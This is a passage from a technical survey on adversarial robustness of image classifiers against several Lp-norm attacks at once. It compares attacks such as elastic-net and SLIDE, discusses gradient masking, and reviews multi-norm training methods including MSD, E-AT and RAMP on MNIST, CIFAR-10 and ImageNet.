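Theorem 1 shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but it does not show that this is the case for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They suspect that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial features that behave like the weak features. They also trained networks on real images, both against attacks in one norm and against attacks in several.

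Later papers sometimes interpret the theorem more broadly. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls mutually exclusive perturbations a fundamental limitation, in which improving resistance to one attack inevitably reduces resistance to another. In its CIFAR-10 measurements, however, training against Lp attacks improved resistance to most semantic attacks, which make larger but natural-looking changes, while training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance under Lp norms.

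In the theoretical distribution, the weak features have normally distributed noise, so any set of weak values could come from either class, and the L∞ budget of 2η is large enough to swap the class means. For photographs, by contrast, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual budget. If all images of different classes are at least that far apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest image makes no errors for L∞ budgets below 0.106, or about 27/255.

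That result is about which classifiers exist, not which ones training can find. It also depends on how well the available images represent the classes. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) calculated that the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 images stays at zero up to an L∞ budget of 40/255. (That budget is more than half the smallest gap that Yang and colleagues found, so the calculation probably didn't include every class or image.) But when the paper treated each image as the centre of a cloud of similar images, the lowest possible error was 25% in one setting with an L2 budget of 3.

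Neither L∞ result rules out a conflict between L∞ and L1. Two images that differ by 0.212 in a single value have an L1 distance of only 0.212, far below the L1 budget of 12. The proof's argument applies only if an L∞ perturbation of one image and an L1 perturbation of an image from another class can produce the same picture. With budgets of 8/255 and 12, the original images must have an L1 distance of at most about 108, or an average difference of 9/255 per value. Photographs of different objects rarely match that closely, so such unavoidable conflicts are probably uncommon at these budgets, but Yang and colleagues measured only L∞ distances.

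Direct evidence shows that networks can resist perturbations under several norms at once when the budgets are smaller. Croce and Hein trained an MNIST network and proved that, for 79.2% of 1,000 test images, its answer was correct and no perturbation within an L1 budget of 1, an L2 budget of 0.3 or an L∞ budget of 0.1 could change it. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, the figure was 35.4%. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 53% of unmodified images correctly, and its L∞ budget was a quarter of the usual 8/255.

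## How adversarially trained classifiers do against attacks under other norms

On photographs, training against L∞ attacks usually gives a network some protection against L2 attacks and less against L1 attacks. On MNIST, it can give almost none against either. How much protection the network loses under these other norms depends on the perturbation budgets, its architecture and the strength of the test attack. Some well-known results used very large perturbations.

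### The elastic-net attack

Testing a network under L1 takes an attack that keeps the sum of the changes small. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built one by adding an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Their elastic-net attack has no fixed budget. It looks for a small perturbation that makes the network choose a target class t:

minimise over δ: c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

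f(x + δ) = max( max over j ≠ t of Zⱼ − Zₜ, −κ )

Zⱼ is the network's score for class j on the perturbed image. The value of f falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence setting. A larger κ gives larger perturbations that are more likely to fool other networks too. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping δ small. The attack searches over nine values of c, with 1,000 steps for each, and keeps the successful adversarial example with the least distortion.

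With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's attack. With a positive β, a shrinkage step follows every gradient step. It resets any value that has changed by β or less to its original level and reduces the size of every other change by β. If β is 0.01, a perturbation of (0.3, −0.004, 0.008, −0.05) becomes (0.29, 0, 0, −0.04). Because this removes small changes, the attack concentrates on few pixels.

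On an undefended MNIST network, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 size of the perturbations from 22.6 to 13.6 but increased their L∞ size from 0.51 to 0.85. The attack succeeded every time at both settings.

### Transfer to an L∞-trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and invited other researchers to attack it within the same budget. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (2017). They generated adversarial examples against three undefended networks with the same architecture, then tested the examples on the defended network. The table gives results for 1,000 test digits, with distortion averaged over the successful attacks.

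| Attack | Goal | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | chosen class | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 50 | chosen class | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 0.6 | chosen class | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | any error | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | any error | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
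| PGD, L∞ budget 0.8 | any error | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

In attacks aimed at a chosen class, the elastic-net attack outperformed PGD with half the L1 distortion and slightly less L2 distortion. Its L∞ distortion was the maximum possible, because at least one pixel changed from black to white or from white to black.

Sharma and Chen conclude that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. But the perturbations behind the 98.5% figure are not small under any norm. A typical MNIST digit has an L2 norm of about 9, so an attacker could erase it with a perturbation whose L2 norm is only slightly larger than 7.7. The PGD comparison is also extreme, because an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 or more can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart.

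The visual evidence consists of example images. For untargeted attacks, Sharma and Chen compared PGD at 0.8 with the elastic-net attack at κ = 10, which has the same average L∞ distortion. The elastic-net images look much cleaner, but the attack succeeded only 39.9% of the time at that setting.

They also tried training the network against larger L∞ budgets. At 0.3 it reached 91.1% accuracy under attack, but at 0.4 it labelled only 11.35% of clean digits correctly. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had probably learned to give the same answer for every image. Raising the L∞ budget enough to cover the elastic-net attack's large pixel changes therefore doesn't work on MNIST.

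### Networks trained against a single norm

Tramèr and Boneh attacked their networks directly instead of relying on transfer. They trained separate networks against each norm and tested each on 1,000 images, counting an image as resistant only if every attack they tried under that norm failed. The perturbation limits on MNIST were 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, and those on CIFAR-10 were 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255, or 7.8, for L1.

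| Dataset | Trained against | Clean | Under L∞ | Under L2 | Under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| MNIST | L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| MNIST | L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | – | 66.2% |

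On MNIST, a network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks did about as badly under L1 and L2 attacks as one with no adversarial training. Resistance carried over much better between L1 and L2, but resistance to either one gave no useful protection against L∞ attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network was 50 points less accurate than the L1-trained one under L1 attacks, but only 18 points more accurate under L∞ attacks. Union accuracy was 16.4% after L∞ training and 53.1% after L1 training, so a defender who could train against only one of these attacks should have picked L1. That choice may not be right at other budgets, since the L∞ budget used here, 4/255, is half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

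### How L∞ training can mask gradients

The 11.3% for the L∞-trained MNIST network would have been much higher if Tramèr and Boneh had tested only with gradient-based attacks. Under an L2 budget of 2, the network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD and 78.4% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original using only the network's predicted labels. Under L1, the network's accuracy was 66.9% against a gradient-based attack and 15.0% against a gradient-free one.

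Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight and acted as thresholds on individual pixels. In the network that Mądry and colleagues used for their competition, each of the three gives an output of roughly:

a · max(0, x − b)

Here x is the brightness of one pixel. The threshold b is 0.3 for the first two filters and 0.7 for the third, and the weights a are 0.6, 1.34 and 0.86, respectively. Most MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, where all three filters still give zero, or lower a white one to 0.7, where the first two stay active and the third just reaches zero. The thresholds therefore remove most of the attack's effect. PGD can still search properly within this range because the loss is smooth there, though rather flat.

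An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white. Each one then raises the output of the second filter from 0 to 1.34 × 0.7 = 0.94, which can change the network's answer. But all three filters have a gradient of zero while a pixel is black, so the gradient gives almost no information about which four pixels to choose. The loss is flat at the starting point, and the gradient there doesn't direct PGD towards the sharp changes further away.

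The effect is strong enough to reverse which network looks more robust. Under L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network scored higher than the L2-trained one (78.1% versus 74.7%), but under all L2 attacks its accuracy was far lower (11.3% versus 71.8%). Ordinary L∞ training unintentionally produced the thresholds that hid this weakness, because they work well against L∞ attacks on nearly black-and-white images.

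Comparing attacks with and without gradients helps detect gradient masking, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Gradients give an attacker extra information, so an attack without them should normally do worse. This held for the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 19.4% and 17.6% under two gradient-based L1 attacks and 52.7% under the gradient-free one. The network's poor L1 result is real, and the comparison shows no sign of masking.

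Even without masking, a test that uses a slow L1 attack for a few steps can overestimate how well L∞ training carries over to L1 attacks. Following the steepest direction under L1 is very slow because it changes only the single value with the largest gradient at each step. Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, changes a small percentage of the values at once, choosing those with the largest gradients and skipping any that are already at the limit of the valid range.

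### Tests on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in eight ways. Besides L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, they used elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed images, and adversarially placed fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). For each attack they used six perturbation sizes and computed a score:

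score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the best six accuracies from training against that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well as networks trained specifically for the attack. The table shows how the scores changed as the L∞ training budget grew. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average of six others |
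|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Moderate L∞ training helped against every group of attacks. Training beyond 8/255 improved results under L∞ but worsened them under other attacks, which tests under L∞ alone would not have shown. Training against L2 with a budget of 2400/255, or 9.4, gave a better balance, with scores of 79.6 under L∞, 88.5 under L2 and 50.7 on the other six attacks. All these attacks aimed for one random wrong class, so the underlying accuracies are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks.

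Robustness to attacks under other norms also depends on architecture. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. They ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images with budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. The ResNet-50 below is one of the networks from earlier papers that their table also includes. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. T and B denote smaller and larger versions.

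| Network | Clean | Under L∞ | Under L2 | Under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.9% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The stem, the part of the network that first processes the image, normally cuts the image into separate patches. A convolutional stem instead shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. Switching ConvNeXt-T to a convolutional stem added less than one point of accuracy under L∞ attacks but about ten points under both L2 and L1 attacks. Singh and colleagues don't know why it helps so much.

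A change in training can also improve accuracy under one norm and reduce it under others. Adding heavy data augmentation to a pre-trained ConvNeXt-T with the standard stem raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% under L∞ but lowered it from 42.4% to 38.1% under L2 and from 18.9% to 14.9% under L1. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved accuracy under all three norms.

The norm balls have the same shapes for every network, so these differences show that the measured loss depends on more than those shapes. Theorem 1 describes a task where the conflict is unavoidable, but on ImageNet some of the loss was avoidable without training against the other norms.

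### Comparing budgets across norms

An L∞ attack of 4/255 leaves 71% accuracy and an L1 attack of 7.8 leaves 16%, but accuracy may be lower under the L1 attack only because 7.8 is a large L1 perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image.

Converting between the norms doesn't settle this, because neither norm ball contains the other at these budgets. Each attack is therefore larger under one norm and smaller under the other.

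Comparing networks under the same attack avoids some of the problem. Under the same L1 attack, Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network had 16.4% accuracy and their L1-trained network had 66.2%. Under the same L2 attack on MNIST, accuracy was 11.3% after L∞ training and 71.8% after L2 training. Networks could clearly resist these attacks, so the L∞-trained ones failed because of their training, not because the task had become impossible. However, the comparison can't show that a person would find the two kinds of perturbation equally mild.

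Kang and colleagues chose perturbation sizes so that different attacks could be compared at about equal difficulty. For each attack, the smallest size is the largest one that lowers the accuracy of a network trained against that attack by only about three points. The largest size either brings such a network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Between these limits, they chose six sizes that were about as hard for networks trained against the attack as their six L∞ sizes were for networks trained against L∞ attacks. Because difficulty is measured on adversarially trained networks, the scale would shift if training methods improved more for one norm than for another.

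Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest another rough way to convert budgets between norms. They attacked the same undefended networks under different norms and recorded the average size of the successful perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the smallest averages were 0.018 under L∞, 0.39 under L2 and 6.1 under L1. If perturbations of these sizes are equally strong, an L∞ budget of 4/255 (0.0157), which is 0.87 times the L∞ average, corresponds to an L1 budget of 0.87 × 6.1 = 5.3. The table uses this method to convert the budgets in the tests by Tramèr and Boneh and by Singh and colleagues.

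| Dataset | L∞ budget | Matching L2 | L2 in the test | Matching L1 | L1 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 18.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.34 | – | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.1 | 2 | 64 | 75 |

By this measure, the L1 and L2 attacks on MNIST were weaker than the L∞ attack, so the objection does not hold for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the L1 budget was about 1.5 times the matching budget, which may account for part of the 55-point fall. On ImageNet, the L2 budget was nearly twice the matching budget, yet the ViT-B was slightly more accurate under L2 than under L∞.

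The conversion between norms is rough. Chen and colleagues' L∞ attack used ten steps at each perturbation size, while the elastic-net attack used thousands. A longer L∞ search would probably have found smaller perturbations, which would raise the matching L1 and L2 budgets and make the test budgets look smaller by comparison. The ImageNet figures also come from 100 images and a different network.

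### What perceptual measurements add

Ideally, budgets under different norms would allow equally visible changes, but a budget in one norm doesn't determine how visible a perturbation is. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) showed this by keeping the L1 budget fixed and also capping the change to each colour value. Both limits applied throughout the attack's search.

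On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, an uncapped attack fooled the network on 89.0% of the images it had classified correctly. With a cap of 4/255, the success rate was still 85.0%. The cap also reduced the median distance from the original images by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. These learned measures of visual similarity compare features from neural networks and aim to approximate human judgement.

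Perturbations within the same L1 budget can therefore differ about threefold in measured visual distance, even when they are nearly equally effective. This supports part of Sharma and Chen's argument, since a single norm is a poor guide to appearance. The results are also evidence against the idea that concentrated L1 perturbations are naturally less visible, because the more widely spread ones scored better on visual distance. Shirian and colleagues didn't test human viewers, so these results can't establish which L1 and L∞ budgets look equally mild to people.

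### Results at modest budgets

The loss from changing norms is smaller when the attack's budget under the new norm is modest. Shirian and colleagues also attacked an L∞-trained XCiT-S12, a type of vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 4. The attack succeeded on 28.5% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 96.0% for an undefended ResNet-18 and 8.7% for an L1-trained network. Accuracy under attack, which also counts images misclassified before the attack as errors, was about 64% for the L∞-trained network, 4% for the undefended one and 80% for the L1-trained one.

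Singh and colleagues list 56.1% accuracy under L∞ at 8/255 for what appears to be the same XCiT, so it did better against the modest L1 attack than at the usual L∞ budget. Its protection also extends far beyond the tiny L1 budget that the geometry guarantees. But L1 attacks still succeeded more than three times as often against the L∞-trained network as against the L1-trained one. The networks had different architectures, so the training norm may not explain the whole difference.

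The results with caps fit the idea that L∞ training dealt with many small, widespread changes but left attacks that rely on large changes to a few values. On the undefended ResNet-18, the strongest L1 attack kept over 95% of its success with a cap of 16/255. On the L∞-trained XCiT, the same attack kept less than 95% even with a cap of 64/255. The pattern was weaker with SLIDE, which kept 97% of its success on the XCiT at 64/255.

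A weaker version of Sharma and Chen's result also holds. Their untargeted elastic-net attack at κ = 10 made changes with average L1 and L2 sizes of 19.2 and 2.6, almost exactly equivalent to an L∞ budget of 0.3 in the exchange-rate table. It fooled the defended network 39.9% of the time without using that network's gradients, whereas their PGD examples with budgets up to 0.3 failed to transfer.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tests ten more recent CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained against L∞ attacks. On average, their accuracy was 12.3 points lower across several norms than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. The models average 63.6% under L∞, so their accuracy under the worst norm would be about 40%. All four models that Talluri examined in detail were least accurate under L1 attacks.

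These figures are weak evidence of the size of the loss. Talluri lists L1 budgets from 1 to 10, L2 budgets from 0.1 to 2 and L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, but doesn't say which the averages use. An L∞ budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual one and would leave almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the averages probably exclude it. The only L1 attack was the elastic-net attack. The paper's abstract also gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2.

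Testing at a single small budget can hide a loss in accuracy, while testing at a single very large one can exaggerate it. Kang and colleagues found that an L2-trained network seemed to resist slight elastic warping well but failed when the warps were larger. Plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, and comparing it with that of a network trained specifically against the attack, avoids both errors.

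## Training against several norms at once

If a network resists attacks under only one norm, the direct remedy is to train it against attacks under several. The inner problem of adversarial training then covers the union of several norm balls. Networks trained this way keep useful accuracy under each of those norms, but the attacks take several times as much computation, and a network trained against a single norm still resists attacks under that norm better.

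### The average and max strategies

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions of this training. With S₁, …, Sₙ for the sets of perturbations that the n attacks allow, the objectives are:

average: min over θ of E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

max: min over θ of E[ maxᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Both strategies run every attack on every image. If the L∞ attack raises the loss on an image to 0.4 and the L1 attack raises it to 1.9, the average strategy trains on both adversarial examples, while the max strategy trains only on the L1 example. The max strategy therefore directly targets union accuracy.

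With n norms and K steps per attack, the attacks take nK forward-backward passes per image. The weight update adds n passes under the average strategy and one under the max strategy. For three norms and ten steps, the totals are 33 and 31, compared with 11 for a single norm. The increase can be larger when some norms need longer attacks. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used 40 steps for L∞ and 100 each for L1 and L2, so the attacks took 240 passes per image, six times as many as the L∞ attack alone.

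### Making the L1 attack fast enough

Under L1, a plain PGD step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 20 steps can alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Tramèr and Boneh's sparse L1 descent attack, SLIDE, spreads each step over more values:

1. The attack computes the input gradient g.
2. It selects the values whose gradients are among the largest in size, above the q-th percentile.
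3. It changes all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the absolute changes add up to the step size γ.
4. It projects the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

For g = (2, −1, 0, 1.5) and γ = 0.4, the plain L1 step is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), and the SLIDE step with q = 50% is (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2). If the loss were linear, the plain step would raise it by 0.8 and the SLIDE step by 0.7. SLIDE raises the loss slightly less per step but changes many more input values in the same number of steps.

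When q was fixed during training, the network overfit to the attack, much as networks overfit to single-step attacks of one size. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew q at random between 80% and 99.5%, so that each step changed between about 15 and 614 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The attack was still too weak with 10 steps, so they used 20.

### What the two strategies achieved

The table shows their results with the same budgets as their single-norm tests: 4/255 for L∞ and 7.8 for L1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1 on MNIST.

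| Dataset | Strategy | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Ideal union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average | 91.1% | 64.1% | – | 60.8% | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | max | 91.2% | 65.7% | – | 62.5% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| MNIST | average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% | 71.8% |
| MNIST | max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% | 71.8% |

The ideal is the union accuracy of a network that matches the specialist under every norm and whose failures under the different norms overlap as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, the specialists reached 71.0% accuracy under L∞ and 66.2% under L1, so the ideal is 66.2%.

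The max strategy came within about five points of that and beat the best single-norm network by eight points. Its union accuracy was 1.4 points below its accuracy under L1 alone, so it resisted the L∞ attack on nearly every image where it resisted the L1 attack. Both CIFAR-10 networks classified all their training images correctly under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

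Results on MNIST were much worse, partly because of gradient masking. The networks again learned threshold filters, which work well against L∞ attacks but leave L1 and L2 attacks without useful gradients. The max network kept 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 59.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. Adding L1 and L2 attacks to the training didn't remove the filters, because those attacks also relied on gradients and missed the same weaknesses. Training on gradient-free attacks might help, but they require a lot of computation.

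### Attacks that mix perturbations

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one kind of perturbation on each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who combine two kinds, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other.

For one of these tests, they trained networks with the max strategy against L∞ noise and against rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. The mixed attack applies random rotations and shifts within β times those limits, adds L∞ noise of up to (1 − β)ε to each result, and keeps the most damaging one. At β = 0.5, for example, it can turn an MNIST digit by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel by up to 0.15.

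| Dataset | Perturbations | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On MNIST, mixing noise and rotation lowered the network's accuracy by 21 points without exceeding the combined budget. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that this mixture can be stronger than either perturbation alone, even against a linear classifier. Mixing two Lp norms, by contrast, gives no advantage against a linear classifier, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about three points. Training on several types of perturbation therefore protects fairly well against mixtures of norms, at least in this test, but not against mixtures of noise and movement.

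### Multi steepest descent

Running the attacks separately wastes computation because each computes its own gradients. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one gradient and uses it to make three candidate perturbations: an L∞ step, an L2 step and a sparse L1 step, each projected onto the ball for its norm. The network classifies all three, and the attack continues from the candidate with the highest loss.

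Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass. If forward and backward passes take equally long, that is twice the work of an ordinary PGD step, so K steps take as much work as about 2K PGD steps, compared with 3K for the max strategy. The attack can also move from one ball to another during the search, though a switch may undo earlier progress. For example, if an L1 step has changed one value by 0.5, moving to the L∞ ball cuts that change to about 0.03.

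On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, compared with 40.6% for the better of the two simple strategies. On MNIST, they reported 58.4% compared with 42.1%, using Tramèr and Boneh's budgets. But Tramèr and Boneh's own max network had reached 52.4% at those budgets, so much of the MNIST gap may come from differences in training or testing.

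### Leaving out the middle norm

Attacking each batch under only one norm takes less compute. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, picks L1, L2 or L∞ at random. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein proposed in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), drops L2 and alternates between L1 and L∞, adapting how often it uses each. E-AT takes K attack passes per image, the same as training against a single norm.

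The reason for dropping L2 is geometric. A linear classifier that resists L∞ perturbations up to 8/255 and L1 perturbations up to 12 also resists L2 perturbations up to 0.61, more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein conjectured that this would hold approximately for them too.

They also found that a defender can start from a network already trained against one norm. A ResNet-18 trained only against L∞ had 7.7% union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three epochs of E-AT raised it to 42.2%, while accuracy under L∞ fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Full E-AT training from random weights did little better, with 42.4% union accuracy. The three epochs took eight minutes at 160 seconds each, not counting the training of the original L∞ network, which a defender can often download.

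### RAMP

Training an L∞-robust network on L1 attacks quickly erodes its L∞ resistance. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, try to preserve it by comparing the network's outputs under the two attacks. For every image that the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, they add a penalty:

KL = Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ / rⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability that the network gives class j under the L∞ attack, and rⱼ is the probability under the L1 attack. The penalty is zero when the two outputs agree, and 0.33 when p = (0.8, 0.2) and r = (0.4, 0.6). The full loss is the max strategy's loss over the two attacks plus λ times this penalty.

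When training from scratch, RAMP also uses clean images to limit the loss of clean accuracy. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares the two weight changes layer by layer. In each layer, it adds part of the clean change to the adversarial one if the two point in similar directions, and discards the clean change if they conflict.

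The two attacks take 2K passes per image. On one A100 processor, an epoch of ResNet-18 training took 78 seconds with E-AT, 157 with RAMP and 219 with the max strategy. At those rates, the 80 epochs that Jiang and Singh used would take 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 hours.

### Comparing the methods at equal budgets

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The clean and union columns show accuracy after training from scratch, and the fine-tuning column shows union accuracy after briefly fine-tuning an L∞-robust network.

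| Method | Attack passes per image | Time relative to E-AT | Clean | Union | Union after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | K | 1.0 | 83.9% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Average | 3K | 3.0 | 84.6% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Max | 3K | 2.9 | 80.4% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| MSD | about 2K | 1.9 | 81.1% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| E-AT | K | 1.0 | 82.2% | 42.4% | 42.2% |
| RAMP | 2K | 2.0 | 81.2% | 44.6% | 42.9% |

Union accuracy varies by less than five points across the six methods, although computation varies threefold. The average strategy is the worst choice if union accuracy is the goal, because it takes the most time and does no better than picking a norm at random. MSD matches the max strategy's union accuracy and takes two-thirds as long, but it doesn't show the six-point lead it had in Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. RAMP leads the max strategy by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the variation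 between runs.

E-AT scores about two points below the best methods when training from scratch, and almost matches them in fine-tuning. Dropping the L2 attack did not reduce accuracy under L2 at this budget, where E-AT had 67.5% and the max strategy had 66.0%.

That result depends on the budgets. Jiang and Singh also trained networks from scratch with a smaller L∞ budget and with a larger L2 budget:

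| L∞, L2 and L1 budgets | E-AT union | Max union | RAMP union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |

At an L2 budget of 1.5, far beyond the 0.61 that the argument from linear classifiers covers, E-AT's accuracy under L2 fell to 25.5%. At an L2 budget of 1.0, L∞ was still its weakest norm and union accuracy was 40.3%, so E-AT also works at budgets somewhat above 0.61. RAMP avoids the problem by choosing its two norms according to the volumes of their balls, which gives L2 and L∞ at an L2 budget of 1.5. The extra protection lowered clean accuracy, which was 74.4% for RAMP and 83.5% for E-AT.

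Larger networks raise union accuracy more than the choice of method does. At the same budgets as the ResNet-18 comparison, fine-tuning a WideResNet-70-16 that had trained on extra images gave a union accuracy of 51.6% with E-AT and 53.3% with RAMP. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning an XCiT-S transformer gave 23.4% with E-AT and 29.1% with RAMP, at budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1. An ImageNet epoch took 10.6 hours with E-AT, 22.6 with RAMP and 28.2 with the max strategy.

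### Choosing one attack from a long list

Running every attack takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* covers 21 attacks: L∞, L2 and L1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, and 18 others such as blur, fog and elastic warping. Its method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), uses only one attack per weight update. It treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves dividing trials among options whose rewards are uncertain.

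CAS rewards an attack if the loss under that attack has been falling in recent updates. It also gives the attack credit for changes in the loss under other attacks. If the L1 loss falls between two L1 updates and blur accounted for three of the ten updates in between, blur gets 30% of the credit. With R for the total reward, N for the number of updates so far and Nᵥ for the number that used attack v, the score is:

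score = exp(αR) + √(2 · ln N / Nᵥ)

The second term raises the scores of attacks that CAS has rarely used. After 1,000 updates, it adds 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. CAS then picks attacks at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores and to importance weights that the defender sets.

Ten epochs of fine-tuning took 2,408 seconds (40 minutes) with CAS and 47,241 seconds (13 hours) with the average strategy. Nearly all of the time saved comes from using one attack at a time, since SAT, which also does this, took 2,387 seconds. The bandit added little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all the attacks, with the three norms counting for half, was 51.8% for CAS and 51.4% for SAT, with standard deviations of about 0.4 points. Over the three norms alone, CAS was slightly worse, at 52.9% against 53.8%.

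These averages are a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst norm for each image. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiment, E-AT averaged 53.7% over the three norms at the same budgets, but its union accuracy was 42.2%.

### Sending each image to a suitable expert

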